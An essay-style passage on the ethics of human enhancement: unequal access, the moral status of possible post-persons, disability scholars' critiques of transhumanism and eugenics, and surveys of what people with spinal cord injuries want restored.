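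Bostrom takes this as an argument for moving quickly. About 150,000 people die every day without having had the chance to become posthuman, so the sooner the technology arrives, the fewer people will miss it. But that follows only if the technology reaches people soon after it exists. If a treatment for ageing came ten years early and then cost a million dollars for forty years, nearly all of those 150,000 would still die without it. Bostrom does qualify his claim with "other things being equal", and a treatment that only some people can have may still be worth having, just as hospitals perform kidney transplants even though there are too few kidneys for everyone who needs one.

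### Height and immunity

When rich people buy an enhancement, how much everyone else loses depends on what it does. A tall man in a queue can see over the people in front of him, but if everybody grew by the same amount, he would see no more than before. Economists call goods like height positional, because their value depends on how their owner compares with others. Immunity to a disease protects a person whether or not anyone else has it, and it also protects her neighbours if she can no longer infect them. Knowledge benefits other people too, since a cure helps patients who could never have discovered it.

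| Enhancement | If only the rich have it | If everyone has it |
|---|---|---|
| Greater height | They gain at other people's expense | Hardly anyone gains |
| Stronger immunity | They gain, and others may catch less from them | Everyone gains |
| Longer healthspan | They gain, and may hold on to jobs and wealth for longer | Everyone gains, though jobs and pensions have to change |
| Greater intelligence | They win more competitions, but others may benefit from what they discover | Competitions stay as hard to win, but there are more discoveries |

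Companies that screen embryos sell both absolute and relative goods. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026), Nucleus Genomics says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence. A child who escapes a severe disease is better off whatever happens to other children, whereas an extra inch helps her mostly if others don't get it too. Fechtel, in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026), criticises such companies for pressing parents to help their children compete from the start of life. A better chance of getting into MIT, which Genomic Prediction's co-founder held out to parents, is a purely relative good, because MIT would have no more places if every applicant's parents had paid.

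In *The $25,000 Embryo Audit* (2026), the broadcaster Kim Komando puts the price of Herasight's scoring service at $25,000. For a family choosing among ten embryos, that is roughly $4,000 per expected IQ point, on top of the cost of IVF. Most families could not afford it, but many American private schools charge as much for one year. At its present size, the gain adds a little to the large advantages rich children already have. The gain would matter more if the same families bought the service in every generation and married one another, because the gains would accumulate.

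### Veit's reply

In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, Bostrom and Rebecca Roache describe the worry that an enhanced elite might gain "socially significant amounts of power". The philosopher Walter Veit (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Threat of Inequality*, an essay he first published in 2018, sets out the argument for a ban like this:

1. Human enhancement makes existing inequalities worse.
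2. Inequality harms society.
3. Policymakers should prohibit new technologies that harm society.
4. Therefore they should prohibit human enhancement.

Veit rejects all three premises. He disputes the first by saying there is no evidence that cognitive enhancement increases inequality and some evidence that it reduces inequality, since modafinil seems to help people with lower starting scores the most. He adds that if an expensive enhancement raised wages, people could borrow to pay for it, as students do for university, and some employers would pay for it, as they now pay for coffee.

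Pills could do more than embryo selection to narrow the gap in ability between people, though modafinil's effects are too small to close much of it. Embryo selection doesn't narrow the gap, because the expected gain is the same whether or not the parents are clever. Loans would also work differently for embryo selection, since the parents would owe the money and the child would earn the higher wages.

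Equal access would not guarantee equal results either. The Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* compares cognitive enhancement with computers, which have made highly specialised thinkers more productive while pushing many other workers into low-paid service jobs. Even a cheap drug that everyone took could have the same effect if it let one skilled person do the work of several.

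Veit disputes the second premise, arguing that the benefits could outweigh the harm. One enhanced scientist might find a cure, and even a 10 per cent rise in productivity would add up over the years. He doubts that anyone would object to a surgeon taking a drug to concentrate better merely because it gave her an edge over her colleagues. This is a good answer for enhancements that produce shared goods, but not for those that produce relative ones, such as extra height, which doesn't help anyone else.

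Veit's strongest argument is against the third premise. A ban would create a black market, which might push prices up and leave enhancement to rich people with few scruples. People could also travel to countries that allowed it, and it is unclear what a court should do with a child whose parents had broken the law. He prefers public funding and mentions Bostrom's proposal of subsidies or free access for poor families.

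A ban on enhancing height, if it worked, would spare people a pointless competition, but a ban on a drug for healthspan would shorten some lives without lengthening any. The worry about inequality is therefore a reason to subsidise the enhancements transhumanists care about most. But subsidies need political support, and if Bostrom and Roache are right about power, a government would do well to set them up before an enhanced elite exists to vote against them.

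### Buchanan's threshold

Subsidizing enhancements would not settle whether enhanced people might have a higher moral status than unenhanced people, meaning that they count for more in their own right. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) imagines a sheep with implants that give it the mental powers of a human being. We would owe the sheep what we owe any person, so its moral status would have risen. Philosophers call a being with a higher moral status than a person a "post-person".

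A posthuman need not be a post-person, meaning a being with higher moral status than ordinary people. Living in good health to 300 is no reason to think that someone matters more than her neighbours. Brennan gives the example of someone who can run at 100 miles an hour, a radical enhancement that gives no reason to debate the runner's moral status. Questions about moral status arise mainly for enhancements of the mind.

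Allen Buchanan thinks post-persons, beings with a higher moral status than persons, are implausible. He favours a Kantian view, on which a person is a being who can act on reasons, hold others to account and be held to account themselves. Everyone who can do this has the same status, however well or badly they do it. *Can There Be Post-Persons and What Can We Learn* (Neiders, 2015) compares this status to a driving licence, which gives poor drivers the same rights as good ones. Buchanan's view explains why a brilliant judge has no more basic rights than a muddled defendant. Enhanced people might reason far better than we do and behave more admirably, but on this view they would have the same basic rights as everyone else, just as saints have no extra rights now.

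On a rival view, what we owe a being depends on its interests, such as avoiding pain or going on living. This view offers unenhanced people less protection. In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2012) points out that beings who were telepathic, lived for hundreds of centuries or felt pleasures we can't imagine would have interests that we lack. They might then be owed more than we are.

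### Agar's fourth level

Agar accepts for the sake of argument that personhood is a threshold, but distinguishes strong thresholds from weak ones. No improvement beyond a strong threshold affects moral status. Beyond a weak one, moderate improvements do not affect it, but very large ones might. He compares a weak threshold with entry to the intermediate class at a Spanish school that has three classes. The school treats all intermediate students alike, whether they barely got in or nearly made the advanced class. Similarly, all human beings might belong to one class that is not the highest.

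Neiders replies that calling the threshold weak doesn't show that it is, because that depends on whether enough improvement in the capacity that makes someone a person could turn her into a different kind of being.

Agar's main argument for a higher class is inductive. Someone who rescued a rock from a burning building and left a cat to die would make a moral mistake, as would someone who rescued the cat and left a person. We therefore already know of three levels of moral status. Agar sees no upper limit to mental powers beyond ours, so he thinks there is probably a fourth level. He can't say what it would take to reach it, and he doesn't expect to be able to, because if we fully understood the reasoning that made someone a post-person, we could do it ourselves and would be post-persons too. He would trust cleverer beings about this, as he trusts the mathematicians who tell him that 0.999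 recurring equals 1.

Each step from rock to cat to person adds a new kind of capacity. A cat can feel, and a person can also answer for her actions, which a cat can't do to any great extent. According to the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011), scientists have used genetic changes to give mice better memories, extra colour vision or lives up to 65 per cent longer. Few people would say that such a mouse ranks morally above other mice. Agar's argument therefore requires a new kind of capacity, as different from reasoning as reasoning is from feeling. More intelligence might produce one, but three cases are too few to make that likely.

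### What post-persons might do to us

Agar's later version of the burning building case, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes it, adds post-persons. If they existed, a rescuer who could save either a person or a post-person, but not both, would have to save the post-person.

Agar worries less about rare emergencies such as fires than about everyday benefits. People think it acceptable to sacrifice persons only in extreme emergencies, for example a few nuclear power workers to save a town. They allow lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys but not on people, even to find a great cure. Agar concludes that post-persons might be entitled to use us in the same way. We might suit their research very well, because they would be descended from us. He also doesn't expect us to get much in return, since doctors would not offer a monkey an expensive new treatment for Parkinson's disease until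 they had treated every human patient.

Agar assumes that post-persons would never abuse their power and would do only what their higher status justified, so their victims could complain only about whoever had created them. Since nobody has a duty to create such beings, he thinks it wrong to risk doing so. He doesn't claim to be certain, and compares the case to climate change, where a moderate chance of a very bad outcome is enough reason to act.

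Agar's argument depends on why it is wrong to kill a person for research. If it is wrong because she can reason and answer for herself, it would still be wrong after post-persons appeared, since she could still do both. Agar's argument works only if it is wrong because no one ranks above her. That is hard to accept, because people could then lose their protection when cleverer aliens landed, even though nothing about those people had changed. Agar's evidence is that, in the cases we know, beings of higher status may use those of lower status, as when people experiment on monkeys. But a defender of the first explanation can reply that this is because monkeys can't reason as we do, not because they rank below us.

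Perhaps people shouldn't experiment on monkeys at all. The Notre Dame reviewer notes that Peter Singer thinks we badly undervalue animals, and suggests that post-persons with better moral judgement might agree with him. If so, they would treat us much better than we treat animals, and probably treat animals better too. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, makes a related objection. Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat us justly, but predicts how we would fare by looking at animals, which people often treat unjustly. The right comparison is with a world in which people did to animals only what was justified, and it is not clear that animals there would be worse off for our existence.

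Douglas adds that even an uncompensated harm might be outweighed. Adding human beings to a world that had only animals would make the animals suffer, but it isn't obviously wrong, because human lives can be very rich. People who became post-persons would also gain, because nobody could sacrifice them so easily, though this would do little for anyone left behind. Wide access would help, because if everyone could become a post-person, only people who refused would have the lower status. Sandberg's morphological freedom protects a person's right to refuse, but on Agar's view she could lose some of her protection against being used if she did.

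Agar is right only if a further kind of capacity matters morally, enhancement produces it, and having it entitles people to use those who lack it. Buchanan's position requires only that a person's protection depends on what she can do, regardless of what others can do. It is easier to defend, though it may not keep us safe. Sparrow thinks the important question is whether post-persons would sacrifice us, whether or not they would be justified, and our treatment of animals does not reassure him. Post-persons might also not count what we do as reasoning, which is close to Porter's fear.

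Jesse Gray (2020) ties moral status to vulnerability, so on his account radically enhanced people might have less of it than unenhanced people. A rescuer who took this view might save an unenhanced person from a burning building before an enhanced one, because the fire could hurt the unenhanced person more.

### Whether assistive technology divides people

Access to assistive technology is also unequal, since many people who need a wheelchair or a hearing aid can't get one. This is more serious than unequal access to enhancements, because people without these devices may be shut out of school or work, while people without an enhancement lack something that nobody has yet had. A screen reader may help a blind woman win a job that a sighted applicant wanted, but he loses only the advantage he had when she couldn't read the application form. She would still benefit if every blind person had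 the same software, whereas the benefit of extra height would disappear if everyone were taller.

Wheelchairs and hearing aids already exist, so reducing the number of people who die without access to them depends on funding and delivery. Bostrom's argument for developing enhancement technology quickly therefore doesn't apply to them.

Assistive devices don't give their users higher moral status either. The man with ALS who speaks through an implant could reason and take responsibility for his actions before his operation, when few people could understand him. The implant made this easier for strangers to see, but they already owed him the same respect.

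## The charge that enhancement devalues disabled people

Disability scholars have asked whether transhumanists extend that respect to disabled people. Transhumanists describe the human body as a set of limits to overcome, and doctors, charities and strangers have long described disabled people's bodies in much the same way. The critics make several claims, and a reader could accept one while rejecting the others.

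### When typical is not enough

Gregor Wolbring, a biochemist and disability scholar at the University of Calgary, was born without legs after his mother took thalidomide. In *Obsolescence and body technologies* (2010), he notes that everyone values some abilities more than others, and he uses "ableism" for what begins when people treat an ability as essential. So far, people have mostly treated abilities typical of the species, such as walking and seeing, as essential. Transhumanists favour abilities beyond that range, and Wolbring expects people to start treating these as essential too. Someone with ordinary eyes, legs and memory who couldn't afford an upgrade would then count as impaired, one of those he calls the "techno-poor impaired".

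Wolbring thinks the pressure to adopt enhancements could start with disabled people. If a society refuses to accommodate a disabled woman's body as it is, she has good reason to accept a technology that changes it, and little reason to want one that only gives her typical abilities. Once she outperforms her colleagues, they may feel they have to follow. Wolbring cites a 2008 poll of 1,427 readers of *Nature*, in which 86 per cent thought there should be restrictions on healthy children under 16 taking drugs to improve their thinking. A third nevertheless said they would feel pressure to give their own children such drugs if others at school were taking them.

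A desirable ability doesn't always become an essential one. People admire musical talent without regarding those who lack it as impaired. But reading did become essential. Dyslexia troubled nobody in a village where hardly anyone could read, and it became a disability when schools and employers began to demand literacy. Wolbring's prediction therefore depends less on what transhumanists believe than on what employers and schools come to require.

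Wolbring also worries about changes that people can't undo. Doctors and parents fitted many children affected by thalidomide with artificial arms and legs. Wolbring, who has sat on the boards of several survivors' organisations, says that most gave the limbs up as soon as they could defy the adults, and that he knows nobody who still wears the arms. They could do this because the limbs were removable. He proposes a "Satisfaction with Abilities scale" to assess, before someone has an irreversible enhancement, how well they could cope with the changes it might bring, including changes in friendships with people who have not had it.

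### Where the risk lies

The philosopher Melinda Hall makes a different complaint in *The Bioethics of Enhancement* (2016). She thinks transhumanists trace misfortune to individual bodies and so draw attention away from its social causes. In a symposium on the book, collected in *Commemorating Foucault I* (Tremain 2019), Hall sums up the assumption she is attacking, that disability means risk and risk means death. Hall takes her method from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who argued that modern governments rule partly by measuring births, illness and length of life. The measurements define what is normal, and people outside it begin to look like a danger to everyone else.

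Hall gives the public health example of the Zika virus, which can damage the brain of a fetus. During the epidemic, officials told women in Central America to avoid pregnancy for several years, although many had no access to birth control. Signs in Hall's university building in Florida told people not to get bitten by a mosquito. Such advice made each woman responsible for a danger that depended largely on mosquito control and health care.

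Embryo selection can have the same effect. A clinic can offer parents an embryo with a lower risk of dyslexia, but not a school that teaches dyslexic children well. Hall's complaint is weaker against the theory of Savulescu and Kahane, who accept that changing someone's surroundings is sometimes the better remedy. In the doctoral thesis *Disability and Human Enhancement* (2023), which answers Hall point by point, Chaproniere adds that changing the body may be reasonable when the surroundings are harder to change, but concedes that prejudice can make society look harder to change than it is.

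The philosopher Catherine Clune-Taylor, another contributor to Tremain's symposium, denies that nature tells us which traits are defects. She uses a test from the biologist Joan Roughgarden. Suppose that a trait arises by mutation about once in a million births, and that people who have it leave a fraction *s* fewer descendants. Natural selection will then hold it at roughly

frequency ≈ (1 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ *s*

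Roughgarden does not count a trait as a genetic defect if it is more common than about 1 in 50,000, the frequency at which a trait that cuts reproduction by 5 per cent would settle. Clune-Taylor says that deafness and blindness are not defects by this test, and that type 1 diabetes no longer is, because insulin allows people who have it to live and raise children.

The test is too crude to settle the matter. Mutations in more than a hundred genes can cause deafness, so deafness could be fairly common even if selection worked against every one of those mutations. But the example of insulin supports Hall, because how much a trait harms someone depends on what other people have invented and are willing to supply.

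Hall (2013) also objects to the way transhumanists talk about weakness. *Vile Sovereigns in Bioethical Debate* criticises Bostrom for comparing the body to a paper hut that sets itself on fire. Hall believes vulnerability and dependence on others are valuable parts of human life, and that people who despise them will despise disabled people most.

Chaproniere points out that Hall also condemns hospitals that refuse organ transplants to disabled patients. Their refusal is unjust only if having a failing heart is bad, so Hall wants people to be less vulnerable too. Hall can't easily say that she is concerned with society and Bostrom with biology, because Bostrom complains that society doesn't pay for research on ageing. In Tremain's symposium, the philosopher Jane Dryden raises a related worry. She quotes the disability scholar Carol Gill, who feels robust among people who know her way of life,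 but whom hospital staff treat as too fragile to live. Praise for vulnerability wouldn't help Gill, who needs the staff to listen to her. Hall accepted Dryden's point that a person can be both vulnerable and self-determining.

### A future without disabled people

Alison Kafer, in *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013), examines what people leave out when they imagine a good future. One example is the utopian village in Marge Piercy's novel *Woman on the Edge of Time*, set in the next century. The villagers argue about whether to breed children for desirable traits, but they have already agreed to remove harmful genes. Kafer notes that neither they nor most readers think this needs debate. In this utopia, as in many others, a better world has no disabled people.

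Rosemarie Garland-Thomson argues in *The Case for Conserving Disability* (2012) that a world without disability would lose stories, knowledge and moral understanding that people could not get in other ways. Sign languages are a good example, since they have their own grammar and poetry and exist because there are deaf people.

But it would be cruel to tell someone in constant pain that she should stay as she is because others learn from her. Eli Clare, a disabled writer whom Dryden discusses, describes denouncing the pursuit of cures from a podium, then seeing a friend who had survived cancer and realising that he had no idea what cure meant to her. Clare now thinks of cure as one tool among many. Garland-Thomson's argument is similarly a reason not to aim at a world without disability, but it doesn't justify refusing treatment to anyone who wants it.

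Transhumanists can reply that they don't aim at such a world. *The Italian Transhumanist Manifesto* (Campa, 2008) proposes to enhance disabled and "normal" people alike and promises not to impose its values on anyone. Chaproniere notes that Sandberg offers morphological freedom as common ground with disabled people who don't want a cure. These commitments protect anyone who refuses, but they don't ensure that refusing stays practical. If most parents chose hearing children, the remaining deaf people might find fewer schools, interpreters and friends who sign, even without coercion.

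*Transreal tracing* (Spiel, 2022) extends the criticism to assistive technology. Katta Spiel, a disabled designer, thinks most such devices serve to make disability less visible. Spiel took photographs of their own body, erased the assistive objects and drew in what might be there instead. In one drawing, fidgeting fingers replace a phone. For critics of this kind, a device that leaves the impairment in place can still be objectionable, because it can teach its user to hide the disability.

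### A difference or a harm

Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that disability, like being gay, makes a person different but does not by itself make them worse off. She relies on the testimony of disabled people who say they are happy as they are. She accepts that a disability can make particular things harder or more painful, and that some people would dislike being disabled even in a society without prejudice and might reasonably want to change.

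If Barnes is right that people who lack a sense are not generally worse off, some of the case for enhancement looks weaker, because it is hard to see why people who gained an extra sense would generally be better off. Chaproniere points out that this applies only to people in general, and that particular individuals could still benefit. Chaproniere also imagines a world in which everyone is deaf. If its people became able to hear and began to make music, they would gain something valuable, even though none of them had missed it. Garland-Thomson could reply that they might also lose something valuable if they stopped signing.

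Chaproniere also argues the reverse, that anyone who thinks it is bad to be disabled will find it difficult to oppose enhancement. Agar can reply that blindness is a loss and that a gigantic intellect would be one too, because on his view the value of a capacity can rise and then fall as the capacity increases.

Savulescu and Kahane mainly reply to the disability critique that their welfarist account doesn't depend on what is normal. If deafness doesn't lower a woman's well-being, she isn't disabled by their definition, and they see no reason to change her. They and Barnes therefore disagree mostly about how often impairments make lives worse once we set prejudice aside. We can't learn much about healthspan from either side's argument. Barnes writes about how well people live with a disability, so someone could accept everything she says and still want a drug that postponed death.

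### Forerunners

James Hughes thinks disabled people and transhumanists should be allies. People who use powered wheelchairs and speech implants already live with technology in and around their bodies, and many have had to fight doctors and officials for control over their own treatment. On this view, they are early examples of how transhumanists want everyone to live. In IEET's *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement*, he describes the activists who denounce cures and prenatal screening as a small minority. He complains that they attacked Christopher Reeve, the actor who broke his neck in a riding accident, for campaigning for a cure.

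Some disabled people agree with Hughes. According to Hall, Wolbring himself identifies as a transhumanist and hopes that a greater variety of bodies will reduce prejudice. David Wasserman fears that new technologies may instead strengthen the habit of ranking people by what they can do. In a later chapter, *Second Thoughts on Disability and Enhancement*, Hall rejects the alliance because she thinks transhumanist arguments depend on denigrating disabled lives.

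A person can use technology without supporting transhumanism, just as someone can wear glasses without wanting infrared vision. We also can't judge whether the activists who object are right by counting them. Chaproniere doubts that the two groups are natural allies but thinks they could work together. If enhancements ever became common, societies would need to remain open to people without them. Disability activists have long campaigned for universal design, the practice of planning buildings and devices so that as many people as possible can use them.

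### The right to one's body and the best child

Heather Bradshaw and Ruud ter Meulen, who work on medical ethics, think transhumanists are divided. Their paper *A Transhumanist Fault Line Around Disability* contrasts Sandberg's morphological freedom, which lets anyone refuse to change, with the idea that people may have an obligation to enhance.

The conflict is sharpest over children. In 2001 Savulescu proposed the principle of procreative beneficence, under which parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one with the best chance of the best life. Hall reports that Savulescu applies it to asthma, intelligence and even bad temper, however weak the link between the gene and the child's quality of life. But morphological freedom gives a deaf woman the right to stay deaf and to regard this as a good way to live, which raises the question of whether she does wrong if she chooses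 a deaf child.

In 2002 an American couple, Sharon Duchesneau and Candace McCullough, both deaf, said they had asked a friend with a long family history of deafness to donate sperm because they hoped for deaf children. Savulescu defended their freedom to do so, although he thinks deafness usually makes a life worse.

His position is consistent, because people can have a right to do things they ought not to do, such as insulting a friend. He supports persuading parents but not coercing them. The right Sandberg defends also concerns a person's own body, while selecting an embryo determines who will be born. On this reading, the two principles are compatible.

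The first of two remaining difficulties is that a woman has to use her own body to fulfil the duty. Hall cites the philosopher Christine Overall, who objects that Savulescu writes of "couples" and hardly mentions women, though every prospective mother would have to go through IVF to do as he recommends. IVF is expensive and carries risks, and it works less well as women age. A woman who would rather conceive without it is using the freedom that Sandberg defends. Savulescu could reply that these burdens sometimes outweigh the duty, but the duty would then bind far fewer people than his principle suggests.

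Sandberg defends a right to morphological freedom partly because people disagree about what happiness is. If that disagreement is deep enough to stop us from imposing one kind of body on adults, parents can't be very sure which child will have the best life. They can be fairly sure that a disease that kills in infancy is bad for a child. They have much less reason to be sure that deafness is, especially if they are deaf themselves and would raise the child among people who sign.

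Bradshaw and ter Meulen distinguish a society's responsibility for whether impairments exist from its responsibility not to abandon people who are at a disadvantage. Even someone who thought Duchesneau and McCullough had chosen wrongly would still owe the couple's children interpreters and good schools. Without this distinction, a duty to have the best child could become an excuse for refusing help to families who had not followed it.

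### The message of selection

When a couple discard an embryo because the child would have Down syndrome, many disabled people take the choice to mean that it would be better if people like them had never been born. Philosophers call this criticism the expressivist objection. The blind bioethicist Adrienne Asch argued that selection lets one trait stand in for a whole person, since the parents reject a possible child because of the only fact they know about it.

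Defenders of selection answer that choosing against a disability doesn't express a judgment about disabled people. Parents who stop after two children don't express contempt for third children. A pregnant woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida isn't insulting people who have it. The folic acid example is weaker than it looks, because the tablet helps a child who will be born in any case, while selection replaces one possible child with another. Still, a couple may discard an embryo because they doubt they could cope, without thinking less of disabled people.

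Overall's work on choosing a child's sex suggests a better version of the objection. She separates one couple's preference for a boy, which may or may not be sexist, from the general practice of selecting boys, which strengthens sexism. Hall applies this distinction to disability, though she doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, because practices shape the preferences that sustain them.

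Officials and clinics, unlike a single couple, make general judgements when they decide which conditions to test for. Denmark has offered prenatal screening to every pregnant woman since 2004, and more than 95 per cent of those who learn that the fetus has Down syndrome have an abortion. Nobody forces them to, but a Dane with Down syndrome could still reasonably wonder what the health service and her neighbours think of her life.

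The objection applies to some enhancements more than others. Parents who choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos reject nine possible children, but those nine don't belong to any group that people look down on. An adult who takes a drug to improve her memory rejects nobody. She might contribute to a culture that values people for having good memories, but no more than someone who wins quiz shows.

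Barnes, as Chaproniere explains, compares cures for disability with a drug that could change a person's sexual orientation. Such a drug would do no harm and would give people more choice in a fair society, but in a prejudiced one gay people would face pressure to take it, and those who refused might find less acceptance. Chaproniere extends this argument to enhancement but opposes a general ban, because outsiders are often wrong about what other people need to live comfortably in their bodies. Transgender people, for example, have suffered when doctors treated their wish for surgery as a symptom of sexism.

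### Eugenics

The most serious charge is that transhumanists are continuing eugenics, the movement that set out to improve humanity by influencing who had children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in its name. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and then murdered disabled patients. In *Transhumanist Utopias*, Hall (2013) traces a continuous line from early twentieth-century health manuals, which recommended sterilising and segregating "defectives", to Savulescu and Bostrom. Hall argues that the wish to improve some people goes together with the wish to prevent others from being born.

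Transhumanism has historical links to eugenics. Clune-Taylor, in Tremain's symposium, discusses Huxley's prediction, made in a 1936 lecture, that "eugenics will inevitably become part of the religion of the future". Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, after publishing his essay on transhumanism. He opposed Nazi race theory but never gave up the hope of improving the human stock. *The Italian Transhumanist Manifesto* names him as a forerunner but calls it "grossly mystifying" to equate transhumanism with the authoritarian eugenics of the past.

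Descent from eugenics does little by itself to prove that transhumanism devalues disabled people. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) describes how genetics and eugenics grew up together in the early twentieth century and remained associated through the 1940s and beyond, although some geneticists opposed eugenics from the start. People don't reject genetics because of that history. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader argument from descent, presenting transhumanism as part of a family of movements with eugenic roots that now drives the race to build artificial general intelligence. Their argument is a good reason to look for eugenic assumptions in new proposals, but critics still have to show that the proposals contain them.

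Transhumanists reply that governments forced the old eugenics on people, whereas parents now choose for themselves. That difference is important, because states sterilised people against their will. But eugenics was also wrong because its supporters ranked human beings by worth, which people can do without state coercion.

Robert Sparrow argues in *A Not-So-New Eugenics* that the reply fails for Savulescu and Harris in particular, because they say parents have an obligation to enhance. If everyone in similar circumstances ought to have the best child, they all ought to have much the same kind of child, and those who use their freedom to choose otherwise do wrong. Hall notes that Savulescu accepted that, if a society favours men, parents have good reason to choose boys, at least until girls become scarce enough to change the calculation. By the same reasoning, parents in a racist society would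 have reason to choose children with paler skin. Savulescu and Kahane later excluded the effects of prejudice from their definition of disability, but the duty to have the best child, as Savulescu first stated it, includes no such exception.

A transhumanist can avoid this result by dropping the obligation. Parents would then be free to use embryo selection or not, and no one could blame them for having a deaf child or a child of average intelligence. They could still face pressure from relatives, doctors and insurers. Their freedom in practice would depend on how well their society treated disabled children.

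## What disabled people ask of technology

Many disabled people complain that those who design technology for them put effort into the wrong things. Ashley Shew, a philosopher of technology, is an amputee, is hard of hearing and has Crohn's disease. In *Ask Disabled People What They Want. It's Not Always Technology*, an extract from her 2023 book, she uses "technoableism" for a faith in technology that treats getting rid of disability as a worthy goal. She thinks people who hold this belief often mean to empower disabled people, but imply that a disabled life is bad until technology fixes it.

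Exoskeletons are motorised frames that strap onto the body and let some paralysed people stand and take steps. A paralysed man wearing one kicked a ball at the opening of the 2014 football World Cup. In *Disabled Body‐Minds in Hostile Environments*, the philosopher Janna van Grunsven (2024) points out that such images leave out limbs that swell in the heat, icy pavements and insurers that may refuse to pay. Many wheelchair users also think the wheelchair does its job well. She quotes Bill Peace, a bioethicist who used a wheelchair and told people who walk to "stop obsessing over walking". Peace died of an infected pressure wound, and van Grunsven notes that some insurers don't pay to treat such wounds.

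Shew's own example is her friend Jill, a paraplegic student who drove a second-hand van with a wheelchair lift. On the day of a college football game, somebody parked in the striped space beside the van, so the lift couldn't unfold. Her building's managers told her to ring the police, who told her to ring the managers. That day Jill needed the car towed, not the ability to walk, and she missed a library event where she had promised to help.

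Read literally, Shew's definition of technoableism is too broad, because it would include a woman who hopes nobody else will ever have nerve pain like hers. But Shew grants that disabled people's problems can include pain, and she walks on a prosthetic foot herself. Her complaint is easier to defend if it is about priorities, namely that designers and donors assume removing the impairment comes first and rarely ask disabled people whether it does. Researchers can partly test this by asking disabled people what their priorities are.

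### Cures and wheelchairs

The writer and activist Laura Hershey made a similar complaint about charity. At eleven she was a poster child for the telethon that the comedian Jerry Lewis hosted for the Muscular Dystrophy Association, and in 1991 she helped organise a protest against it in Denver. Hershey (1997) reports in *From Poster Child to Protester* that the 1996 telethon raised over $49 million, largely on the promise of a cure. The association had very strict rules about who could have a motorised wheelchair. She thought it should also have paid for changes to people's homes and for help with cooking and cleaning.

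Hershey argued that cures appeal to people because everyone can hope for one. Buses with lifts and paid attendants require laws and taxes, so disabled people have to campaign for them. She accepted that some people with muscular dystrophy hoped for a cure, and she did not want all medical research to stop. But she expected the search to take decades, and a cure was low on her own list of priorities.

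Research has since helped some people with the diseases the association covers. Effective drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, have been available since 2016. Many babies with the severe form used to die before age two, but some who are treated early now learn to walk. Money spent on wheelchairs in 1996 would have helped people at once, while research could help children not yet born, so a charity had good reason to fund both. Hershey's objection is strongest against raising money in the name of people waiting for wheelchairs and then spending so little of it on them.

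### Which functions people want back

Researchers have asked people with spinal cord injuries about their priorities since the 1970s. The best-known survey is by the neuroscientist Kim Anderson, who has such an injury herself and published the answers of 681 people in 2004. *The health and life priorities of individuals with spinal cord injury* (Simpson, Eng and colleagues, 2012) reviewed her survey and 23 other studies, covering 5,262 people in all.

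In Anderson's survey, people with tetraplegia, whose paralysis affects their arms as well as their legs, most often wanted to regain the use of their arms and hands. Those with paraplegia, who keep the use of their arms, most often chose sexual function, which 45 per cent ranked first or second, compared with 38 per cent for walking. Simpson and colleagues found that bowel and bladder control also mattered greatly to both groups across the studies. Peace was therefore right that paralysed people don't all dream of walking, but a large minority rank it near the top.

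In *Gaps in recovery priorities*, Samejima, Miyashita and colleagues (2026) surveyed 103 people in Japan with spinal cord injuries about their priorities for recovery, and asked 85 professionals there, mostly therapists, what they thought such people wanted. The professionals underestimated the importance of bladder, bowel and sexual function, and overestimated the importance of blood pressure, mental health and use of the hands. They didn't significantly misjudge the importance of standing and walking. This doesn't support the idea that clinicians are obsessed with walking, though journalists and donors may be. The team recruited mainly online, and suggests that many of the professionals had tetraplegia in mind when they answered.

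People's stated priorities also depend on what researchers ask. For *Surveying people with spinal cord injuries in Brazil to ascertain research priorities*, Faleiros, Braga and colleagues (2023) first asked which research people would like to see. So many answered "stem cells" that the team added a question about their main difficulties, which drew much more practical answers. For *Priority issues for British Columbians living with spinal cord injury*, Backman, Forwell and colleagues asked only about community services, so nobody could choose a cure. Boninger, Bruns and colleagues (2013) surveyed American veterans competing in wheelchair games.

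| Survey | Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson, 681 people | Which function would you most like back? | Arms and hands (tetraplegia); sexual function (paraplegia) |
| Samejima and colleagues, 103 people | The same, with 14 functions to rank | Arms and hands (tetraplegia); bladder (paraplegia) |
| Boninger and colleagues, 57 veterans | What would most improve your quality of life? | Bladder and bowel, walking, and arms and hands all ranked high |
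| Faleiros and colleagues, 496 people | What research would you like? | Stem cells, rehabilitation, cure |
| Faleiros and colleagues, 141 people | What are your main difficulties? | Getting about, 71 per cent; bladder, 69 per cent; bowel, 48 per cent |
| Backman and colleagues, 357 people | Which community needs come first? | Home support, 43 per cent; fair income policies, 38 per cent; educating employers, 34 per cent |

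The Brazilian answer "getting about" covers both difficulty moving and lack of access, so it doesn't show which problem people meant. Pain's ranking also varied with the question. It usually ranked low when researchers asked which functions people wanted to recover, but it was in the top quarter in both broader surveys of people's lives that included it. None of the eleven studies of health priorities that Simpson and colleagues reviewed asked about fatigue.

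These surveys are good evidence that bladder, bowel and sexual function deserve more money and attention than they get. A woman who wants control of her bladder this year may also want to be healthy at 150, but the surveys included no questions about posthuman capacities, so they can't show whether anyone would benefit from them.

### How good life is with a disability

Many people with serious disabilities rate their quality of life as good, although others often imagine that such a life is hardly worth living. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 disabled people and found that 54.3 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, cites a study in which 86 per cent of people with high-level quadriplegia rated their quality of life as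 average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency staff thought they would have an average or better quality of life with the same injury. Not Dead Yet, a campaign group that opposes assisted suicide, chose these figures to make its case, but the study appeared in a medical journal.

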